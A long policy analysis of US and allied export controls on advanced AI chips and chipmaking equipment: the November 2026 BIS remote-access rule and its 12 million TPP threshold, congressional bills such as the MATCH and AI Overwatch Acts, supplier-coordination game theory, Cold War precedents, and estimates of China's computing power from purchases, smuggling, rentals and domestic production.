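This episode shows the risk of relying on review policy to delay a developer. The administration relaxed the policy without asking Congress, for a chip good enough to train large models. A developer that expects the policy to be relaxed again can also build up its data centres and staff while it waits.

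### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order replaced the term. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took that wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

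The new rule addresses three ways a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could previously get their computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It could rent chips in a foreign data centre, get chips diverted through another country, or design its own and have a foreign factory make them.

**Renting.** A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from embargoed countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. A company is considered to be from an embargoed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there or in Macau.

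WilmerHale reads the threshold as covering the total that such companies receive at one site. Suppose an operator in Japan has 5,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese video company and 300 to a Chinese laboratory. Together they use about 14.2 million TPP, so the operator's supplier needs a licence for its next shipment, although neither customer exceeds the limit alone. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the operator instead rents the chips to a Japanese start-up that trains models for the Chinese laboratory, that is still access "for" the laboratory.

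Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the limit if the buildings are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites connected, even if only digitally, to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Exporters have to find out who their customers' customers are. BIS expects an exporter to obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use until the exporter resolves the doubt. This gives data centres a reason to disclose their customers to exporters. The checks still depend on ownership records that a determined customer may be able to falsify.

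The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre begins with permitted customers and later rents too much computing power to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, for which the operator needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn recipients about this. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt. The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia without triggering it.

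Data centres that were providing this much computing power before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift, so an operator with a large Chinese contract can't tell from the rule which prohibition it would be breaking without one.

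The one exemption is for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that only ranks, filters or suggests products or content. A Chinese shopping site can rent thousands of H100s abroad to choose which products to show customers, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover using the chips to write advertisements. BIS says recommenders do not pose the same threat to national security, but the same chips could train a language model overnight, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on how well anyone can check what the chips are doing.

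BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion too high. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. The Commerce Department can add countries, and it warns that any that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export rules. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as subject to a licence requirement, with different exceptions, but the rule's summary names only the five countries.

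**Manufacturing.** A factory that makes an advanced processor must presume that the processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to show this when the chip's designer is from China, one of the five countries or certain other places. The aim is to stop a Chinese firm from designing a powerful chip and ordering it from a foreign factory under a harmless description. The restriction also affects firms from friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

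BIS reviews applications under the data-centre control case by case, so it could grant a Chinese company a licence. In principle, officials could use that discretion to reward developers who allow outside testing. But the dangers BIS cites as reasons for the rule include weapons, cyber-espionage, stolen algorithms and disinformation, all of which involve someone deliberately using AI. Licensing officers have no instruction to consider whether an applicant can control its own AI agents.

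### What 12 million TPP can do

The National Law Review puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832, so a data centre can provide up to 757 H100s to companies from embargoed countries without exceeding the limit of 12 million.

To find how much training this allows, one needs the chips' speed, how much of it they achieve in practice, and how long they run. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so they never sustain their full speed. If they achieve 40% of it, 758 H100s running for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, perform:

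758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is roughly a ninth of the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4, and about 0.5% of the estimate for Grok 4. If the chips achieved only 30% of their full speed, the total would be a quarter lower.

The answer changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Use of H100s at the limit | Total FLOP | Share of GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|---|
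| One site, 16-bit arithmetic, 90 days | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 12% |
| One site, 16-bit arithmetic, one year | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 47% |
| One site, 8-bit arithmetic, 90 days | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 23% |
| One site, 8-bit arithmetic, one year | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 95% |
| Ten unlinked sites, 16-bit arithmetic, 90 days | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 117%, but not in one run |

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, but not for how long. Using 16-bit arithmetic, a developer could match GPT-4's estimated training compute in a little over two years, but its model would be outdated by then. Matching Grok 4 the same way would take more than 50 years. Long runs are also commercially risky because a developer learns late whether its training recipe worked.

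Using shorter numbers helps a customer more. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so a customer can switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and double the number of operations without using any more of its allowance. The doubling in the table is a best case, since some steps in training need greater precision. An 8-bit operation is also less precise than a 16-bit one, so running the same number of operations doesn't guarantee an equally good model.

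Using newer chips barely changes the total speed allowed. The limit is about 333 B200s, fewer than for older chips, but each B200 has a higher TPP. The smaller cluster may be cheaper to run and easier to program, though.

Using several sites makes the largest difference, because ten unrelated operators could each rent 757 H100s to the same Chinese developer and stay within the limit. If the developer connected the sites to train one model, they could become linked data centres and together exceed the limit. Unconnected sites could still run ten separate experiments or serve a finished model to customers, because copies of a model do not need to communicate with each other. The rule therefore restricts a single big training run much more tightly than the total computing power a developer can rent. A supplier to one site may also not know what its customer rents elsewhere, and the control applies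 only to what the supplier knows.

BIS says that a separate control, dating from 2023, already applies to data centres of any size when a company from an embargoed country uses more than half of the computing power. A centre with 400 H100s that rents 300 to a Chinese laboratory provides only 4.7 million TPP, well below the new threshold, but it falls under the older control. To avoid the older control, each of the ten operators in the example would need other customers using at least as much computing power as the Chinese developer.

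The new threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import each year, although the two measure different things. In May 2025, BIS guidance told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, and the new threshold is far below that size. At the power use given earlier, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt without cooling, so they could fit inside an ordinary data centre without anyone outside noticing. Enforcement at this level will depend mostly on contracts and customer records.

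A limit of 12 million TPP is low enough to keep a developer from training a leading model at one rented site abroad. The developer can still do plenty of useful work under the limit, such as small training runs, tests of new training recipes and running a modest chatbot service. The limit also doesn't apply to chips the developer has at home.

### Whether BIS can regulate a service

When a customer rents a chip, they send data to it and receive results, but the chip itself does not cross a border. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale argues that the new rule makes a major exception to that advice, and that it is unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its powers, allows everything in the rule.

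BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. That argument is strongest where a supplier ships chips to a data centre knowing that Chinese companies will use them, because the chips cross a border and BIS has long regulated goods according to their eventual use. It is weaker for an operator that bought its chips lawfully, keeps them where they are and signs a new customer. BIS has to call that change of customer a transfer of the chips, even though nobody else takes possession of them.

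BIS's critics can also point to its earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control remote access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. A company challenging the rule would certainly cite BIS's support for the bill, but that support isn't proof, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

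The dispute also extends to past deals. BIS now says that the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered a data centre whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review considers this reading retroactive. Companies had reason to think that such rentals were lawful, given the earlier advice and the agency's 2025 announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals "significant but contestable". Operators must now decide whether to report rentals that they may not accept were violations.

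The rule still applies despite these doubts. A supplier that depends on BIS for its other licences has good reason to comply while the dispute continues, and many data centres will turn away Chinese customers to avoid the risk. But a successful legal challenge could allow chip rental again after a developer had made plans that assumed it was banned.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could settle part of what the controls forbid and take some of the discretion over chip sales away from the president. Representative Brian Mast's original AI Overwatch Act would have required licences for advanced chips going to countries including China and Russia. BIS would have had to notify Congress before approving a sale, much as the government does for major arms sales. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post criticising the bill for limiting Trump's authority, according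 to Newsmax. Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but that he himself would advise against it.

The Senate put its version into the annual defence bill in July 2026. Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the administration to get provisions removed or changed, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. The companies argued that broad restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips faster. The White House added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, but it had not endorsed the bill by 11 November, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported.

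As of 4 December 2026, the AI Overwatch Act was close to passing but was not law. Eastland reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it in the final defence bill. The package would also contain the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, on chip tracking. Congress had not yet released the final text. It has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, so enactment is likely. But negotiators dropped an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's bill after opposition from Nvidia and the White House.

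The Act aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. This would change little for Chinese buyers at first, because those chips already exceed the limits of the H200 policy. It would mainly stop the president from allowing Blackwell sales during that time, as he did with H200 sales. Other developers need some idea of how long a delay will last to use it for safety work, and 18 months set in law is a firmer basis for planning than a review policy.

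The Remote Access Security Act has had some support from both parties, but it had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act might make that unnecessary. How much they would strengthen the November rule depends on whether the final text covers an operator that merely changes customers, or only the companies that ship the chips.

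## Why supplier countries must act together

A developer that cannot buy a good from one country can try another. Supplier coordination is an agreement among the countries that sell the good to withhold it from a particular buyer. The buyer is not part of the agreement, so it promises nothing, admits no inspectors and may look for ways around the restriction. An arms-control treaty, by contrast, binds the country whose weapons it limits. Friendly governments can coordinate without persuading an adversary to agree, but the arrangement lasts only while each of them would rather withhold the good than sell it.

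The United States can control finished AI chips largely alone, because American companies design the best ones and US export law still applies to those chips abroad. It has less control over the machines that make chips. Dutch and Japanese companies build several kinds of these machines that China cannot yet replace, and with enough of them Chinese factories could make more of the chips that the United States withholds.

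### The temptation to sell

Suppose that countries A and B both make a machine. Either could meet a buyer's whole demand, so the buyer goes without only if both refuse to sell. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that sales are worth 4 to each country if both sell, and 8 to a country that sells alone. Keeping the machine from the buyer is worth 10 to A and 6 to B, because A is more worried about the buyer.

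| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A gets 10, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A sells** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

B does better by selling, whatever A does. A would withhold if it could count on B to do the same, but it can't, so it sells as well. Each ends up with a payoff of 4, although both would have preferred to withhold together.

A can change B's choice by compensating it for withholding. If A gives B 3, B gets 9 by withholding, more than the 8 it would get from selling alone, and A keeps 7. Between governments, this compensation is more likely to be market access, technology or military help than cash.

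If B's machine contains parts from A, A can also threaten to cut off those parts whenever B sells to the buyer. If losing the parts would lower B's payoff by 3, B would get only 5 from selling alone and would prefer the 6 from withholding. A loses nothing if B gives in. If B refuses, A must either back down or punish an ally, and B's manufacturers get a reason to stop using A's parts.

A near-monopoly simplifies the bargaining. If only B makes the machine, no other seller can take B's place, and A has just one government to persuade. But B bears the whole cost of withholding the machine, so it may want more in return.

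The incentive problem is worse when the aim is to prevent accidents. If slowing a careless developer averts a disaster, every country benefits, including those whose companies kept selling. Each government can therefore hope that another country's companies will be the ones to give up sales.

### The understanding of 2023

The first big case involved ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly. During Trump's first term, a Chinese customer ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine from ASML, but the machine contained too little American content for US law to cover it. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a pro-Trump opinion piece, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine. The Dutch have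 kept EUV machines from China since 2019.

Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. ASML makes most immersion machines, but Nikon of Japan makes some. American and Japanese companies compete to sell tools for other steps, such as depositing and etching thin films. When the United States restricted exports of its own tools in October 2022, it therefore risked losing sales to its allies' firms.

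In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment. They did not publish its terms, and each government wrote its own rules.

| Country | Main controls | In force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Tools for making advanced chips; support by Americans for advanced Chinese factories | October 2022, widened October 2023 |
| Japan | 23 types of tool, for work such as cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and inspection | July 2023 |
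| Netherlands | The best immersion DUV machines and some deposition tools, in addition to EUV | September 2023 |

The rules left out many older machines and most spare parts and servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service tools in Chinese factories even when they would no longer allow the same tools to be sold there. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA could not service tools at advanced factories. Without ASML's maintenance, a Chinese factory's share of usable chips would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to an estimate in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

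The three governments later closed some of the gaps. In October 2023 the United States restricted sales of two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Dutch took over licensing for both in September 2024, and in April 2025 they added measurement and inspection equipment to their controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. But in late 2025 heise's *Lithography systems* still described the NXT:1980Di as a machine ASML could sell to China.

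### What ASML sold

ASML's Chinese business grew after the controls began. China accounted for about 15% of the company's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The rise was steepest as the Dutch rules came into force. China's share of revenue went from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) that the site labels as AI-generated.

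China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's total net sales in 2025, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). ASML reported total sales of €32.7 billion that year, so its sales in China were about €9.5 billion. The company said its DUV sales there were stronger than it had expected. IO+ gives China a higher share, 33%, perhaps because it counts only machines, not services. ASML expects China's share to be about 20% in 2026.

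These sales were lawful, and many of the machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. But some make AI processors for Huawei, and Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. Chinese buyers had reason to expect tighter rules and bought early. A partial control that governments plan to widen may therefore speed up the purchases it is meant to prevent, so the timing of any further agreement matters.

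### Negotiation with a deadline

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is Congress's attempt to close the remaining gaps. Congress had not published the final text by 4 December 2026, and the House and Senate versions differ.

The House committee version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require US agencies to identify, within 90 days of enactment, the equipment that China cannot make for itself at scale and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The agencies would begin talks at once with the countries that supply the equipment. After 120 days they would report to Congress on those talks, including any extra incentives that allies might need.

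Within 240 days, the agencies must either certify that every supplier country has adopted controls with the same practical effect as the American ones or list the countries that have not. If they list any, the Commerce Department must impose controls on equipment from those countries. The department may postpone this once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is already taking concrete steps to comply.

The department's power over a Dutch machine would depend on the machine's American content. The House text covers foreign goods with any amount of controlled American content, and it lets the department restrict the supply of essential American components. This is a serious threat to ASML, which gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego. If an ally adopted matching rules, the department could lift its own controls on that country's exports. If the ally later weakened its rules, the department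 would have 60 days to restore the controls. The Act would expire after five years.

According to Zhang, the Senate version sets a 150-day deadline that can be extended by up to 90 days. It also gives officials more discretion, since the Commerce Department would have to act only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm national security. If Trump signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the Senate version's first deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and the House version's on 17 August.

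Chinese factories could keep buying while the talks went on. The House text allows the 60-day postponement only if US agencies report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC already have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

The drafters have narrowed the bill since April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, an early amendment removed a ban on certain etching tools, leaving immersion DUV machines as the only equipment barred from the whole of China. The bill also named five Chinese companies, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, whose factories would face tighter limits on all equipment and support. Eastland reports that a later change would let companies such as ASML service restricted machines with American permission, whereas the earlier text would have banned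 such servicing altogether. How much this loosens the bill depends on how often the United States grants permission.

### The allies' objections

The Dutch government objects first to the method. It argues that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls, and it prefers to judge sales case by case. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, referring to the town where ASML is based. On a visit to Beijing, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters that he wanted to make sure the Act did not pass. Chinese officials have good reason to encourage a split among the suppliers.

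Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of European Union trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relayed a POLITICO report. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with key parts. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on controls and not impose them on each other.

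Šefčovič also called the EU's existing controls effective and said there was "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026). Even if he is right, this doesn't answer the bill's supporters, whose main complaint is about machines and services that Dutch law allows ASML to sell.

The economic objection is stronger. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15% and its operating income by 16 to 17%. Based on 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be up to €4.9 billion a year, though the softened bill might cost much less. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. Hindustan Times notes that Applied Materials and Japan's Tokyo Electron depend on China for an even larger share of their revenue than ASML does. It adds that China makes about two-thirds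 of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, so a shortage of DUV machines would affect buyers outside the AI industry.

Opponents also say the Act would push China to build its own machines. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking-tool market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to figures from the broker Bernstein cited by Hindustan Times. Much of that growth came while ASML could still sell and service most of its older machines, so access to them did not stop China from developing its own. A servicing ban could still speed up that work. One pseudonymous lithography specialist expects that a Chinese company would respond by hiring ASML's local staff and taking its machines apart to learn from them.

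European officials have also noticed that the United States asked them to give up sales of older chipmaking machines while it let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Under the Match Act, a Dutch company would lose business so that China could make fewer AI chips, yet Nvidia had a licence to supply some of the chips China would then lack. Nvidia's halt to H200 sales has weakened this complaint, and the AI Overwatch Act would weaken it further.

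### Washington's reply

The bill's sponsors answer that American companies already bear costs that foreign competitors avoid. The Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* promises the same rules for American and allied firms and presents the deadline as leverage for negotiators. Representative Michael Baumgartner, the lead House sponsor, wants the allies to move "in lockstep", according to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*.

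This is a fair answer on competition, because if ASML and Tokyo Electron can service factories that Applied Materials cannot, American firms lose money and the Chinese factories keep running. The objection about sovereignty still stands, because the sponsors want the threat of imposed rules so that allies cannot refuse.

The Trump administration has been less confrontational. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined the ministers' meeting by video, and Šefčovič said afterwards that Greer was willing to keep discussing the matter, according to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026). But a week earlier, the United States had announced new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU. American officials were asking their allies to give up revenue while adding to their costs elsewhere, rather than compensating them with a side payment.

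Some of the president's supporters dislike the Act because it would limit his room to bargain. Amuse on X argues that Trump can already threaten the Dutch and should be free to accept an imperfect offer. If a president can waive a threat, he can trade it for something else, but the ally knows he may never carry it out. A fixed legal duty makes the threat more believable but gives him less to trade. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the Act with Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December.

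### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments faced the same problem during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies, eventually 17 countries, used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Members agreed unanimously on a common list, and each enforced it through its own laws, without a treaty.

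The Soviet Union did fall behind in computing. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc began to produce compatible copies in the early 1970s. Historians blame several things besides the embargo, including unreliable components, rivalry between ministries and a planning system that rewarded factories for quantity. The decision to copy IBM also committed Soviet engineers to following an older design. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the lag of seven or eight years was due to CoCom.

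CoCom's members departed from the shared controls mostly for the reasons in the payoff table. Western Europe and Japan traded more with communist countries than the United States did, and they often saw less danger in that trade. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter list that CoCom applied to China, and other members followed. During the 1970s the United States asked for many exceptions, which made it harder to refuse other members' requests. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The companies concealed what the machines could do, so a shared list was of little use unless each government checked its own country's exports.

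The closest precedent for the Match Act was in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The administration extended American restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of US firms and to companies that used American technology under licence. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions within five months. ASML would find it harder to defy American restrictions because it needs a continuing supply of American parts, but the episode shows that allied governments may order their companies to disobey.

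The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each decides for itself what to license. Adding an item requires consensus, so any proposal to restrict chipmaking tools would have needed the consent of Russia, a member that is friendly with China and under Western sanctions. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could move faster by themselves in 2023, and they needed no one else's agreement because they made most of the equipment. But a private understanding among three governments gives other countries less reason to regard the controls as a common standard.

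### Countries that host data centres

Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates do not make advanced AI chips, but their data centres can rent them to developers that cannot import them. The United States has strong leverage over these host countries because, under its licensing rules, a host that refuses to cooperate can lose its supply of new chips. It still needs their help, because they have police, customs officers and company registries where the data centres are.

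These governments have good reasons to resist. Data centres bring investment and rent, and Chinese companies are among the largest potential customers. Singapore's economy depends on its reputation as an open trading hub. Malaysia trades heavily with both China and the United States and does not want to choose between them. A host that turns away Chinese customers also takes the blame for a policy it did not write. According to The Standard, even Nvidia warned in July 2026 that a proposed law on remote access could have "a material impact on our business".

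Host countries have so far responded with a mix of cooperation and bargaining. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export or transit of high-performance American AI chips. The Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and strengthen its security as it sought closer ties with American suppliers, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The investment is close to the side payment in the example, since it bought a change of behaviour without threatening G42's existing business. But few hosts have as much money or as strong a bargaining position as the Emirates.

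An alternative supplier would weaken American leverage over all the hosts. Huawei could offer its own chips to a host that found the American conditions too strict, although Chinese buyers already take most of the chips China can make.

### Rare earths and retaliation

China can also make coordination harder by restricting materials that supplier countries need. It refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their DUV rule, China announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two other metals used in electronics.

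If retaliation lowers B's payoff by 3 whenever it withholds, B gets 3 instead of the 6 in the table. A would then have to pay B more than 5 to beat the 8 that B gets from selling alone. That leaves A with less than 5, barely better than the 4 it would get if both countries sold. If retaliation were slightly stronger, paying B would no longer be worthwhile for A.

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Some car factories soon ran short of rare-earth magnets. The two governments settled that round of the dispute over the summer, and the United States lifted restrictions it had placed on chip-design software for China. It also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to the agreement on magnets.

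China announced much broader controls in October 2025. They would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign goods made with American technology. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States did the same with its rule on affiliates of listed companies.

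China used its leverage over rare earths to win concessions on export controls, including one on AI chips, but it did not gain access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips or ASML's EUV machines. The same pressure could work better on smaller suppliers such as the Netherlands and Japan, which have fewer ways to retaliate than the United States does.

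## How restricted developers still get computing power

Chinese developers get computing power from five sources: chips they can still buy legally, smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, Chinese-made chips, and chips stockpiled before a ban. Nobody has a reliable count of the total. Smugglers hide their sales, and when ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms, none would say.

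### A ledger for 2026

The most complete public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and its H20, made for China, as about 0.15.

The table below uses ChinaTalk's figures for three of the sources. The smuggling figure is from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on more evidence. For stockpiles, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei could build 280,000 more Ascend 910C chips from the foreign memory it still had at the start of 2026, or about 215,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's conversion rate.

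| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Who made it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk, from sales data and company filings |
| Smuggled, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI, from prosecutions and press investigations |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk, from known projects plus an allowance for unknown ones |
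| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk, from production estimates and company reports |
| Stockpiled memory, start of 2026 | 215,000 | None given | Epoch AI's chip count, converted |

The first four rows add up to about 3 million H100e. ChinaTalk used a lower figure for smuggling and got a total of 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The sum excludes the stockpiled memory because that memory ends up inside Chinese-made chips. The first row already includes finished chips that companies bought before a ban. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that DeepSeek bought enough Nvidia chips in time to keep training full-scale models inside China.

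Smuggled and rented chips make up about 55% of ChinaTalk's total for China's computing power. Both routes get round the ban on selling advanced chips to China. Even with them, the country was short of computing power, as the total is about 14% of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

A later estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts China's total higher, at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. These figures come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post. Chips that China added after the spring probably account for some of the difference. ServerNews also says that the 16-fold American advantage mentioned earlier refers to capacity for training AI, a narrower measure than the ledger's.

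ChinaTalk tried to check its total by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI companies use. The second part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that inference in China would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Because chips in service work about 55% of the time, companies need around 431,000. Training adds another 128,000, for a total of just under 560,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of all the chips in China are working at any moment, which gives 2.8 million.

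The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last step divides by an assumed share of 20%, and the estimate gives 10% to 30% as the plausible range. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. As a separate check, a Chinese government speech that a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, somewhat below the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China.

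### Chips bought legally

ChinaTalk has the most confidence in its figure for legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, some 237,000 A800s and H800s (the versions with slower connections) in the following year, and then almost 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped those sales in April 2025. The H20s count for only 224,000 H100e in the ledger, although ChinaTalk thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models. The ledger therefore understates how many users Chinese companies can serve.

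The H200 policy of January 2026 could have given Chinese buyers more computing power than smuggling has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that some researchers estimate the policy would let them have just under a million H200s. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so that would be nearly a million H100e, one and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate for all the smuggling of 2024 and 2025. Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* described the shipments as stuck in regulatory limbo, and by November Nvidia had stopped selling the chips.

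### Smuggled chips

*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found limited smuggling that could grow. By the end of 2024, sellers were advertising openly. A 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS's median estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000.

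Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. It first added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, discounted allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e by the end of 2025. It then multiplied the number of sellers in the market inside China by the volume each handled, which gave 700,000. Its figure of 660,000 combines the two estimates.

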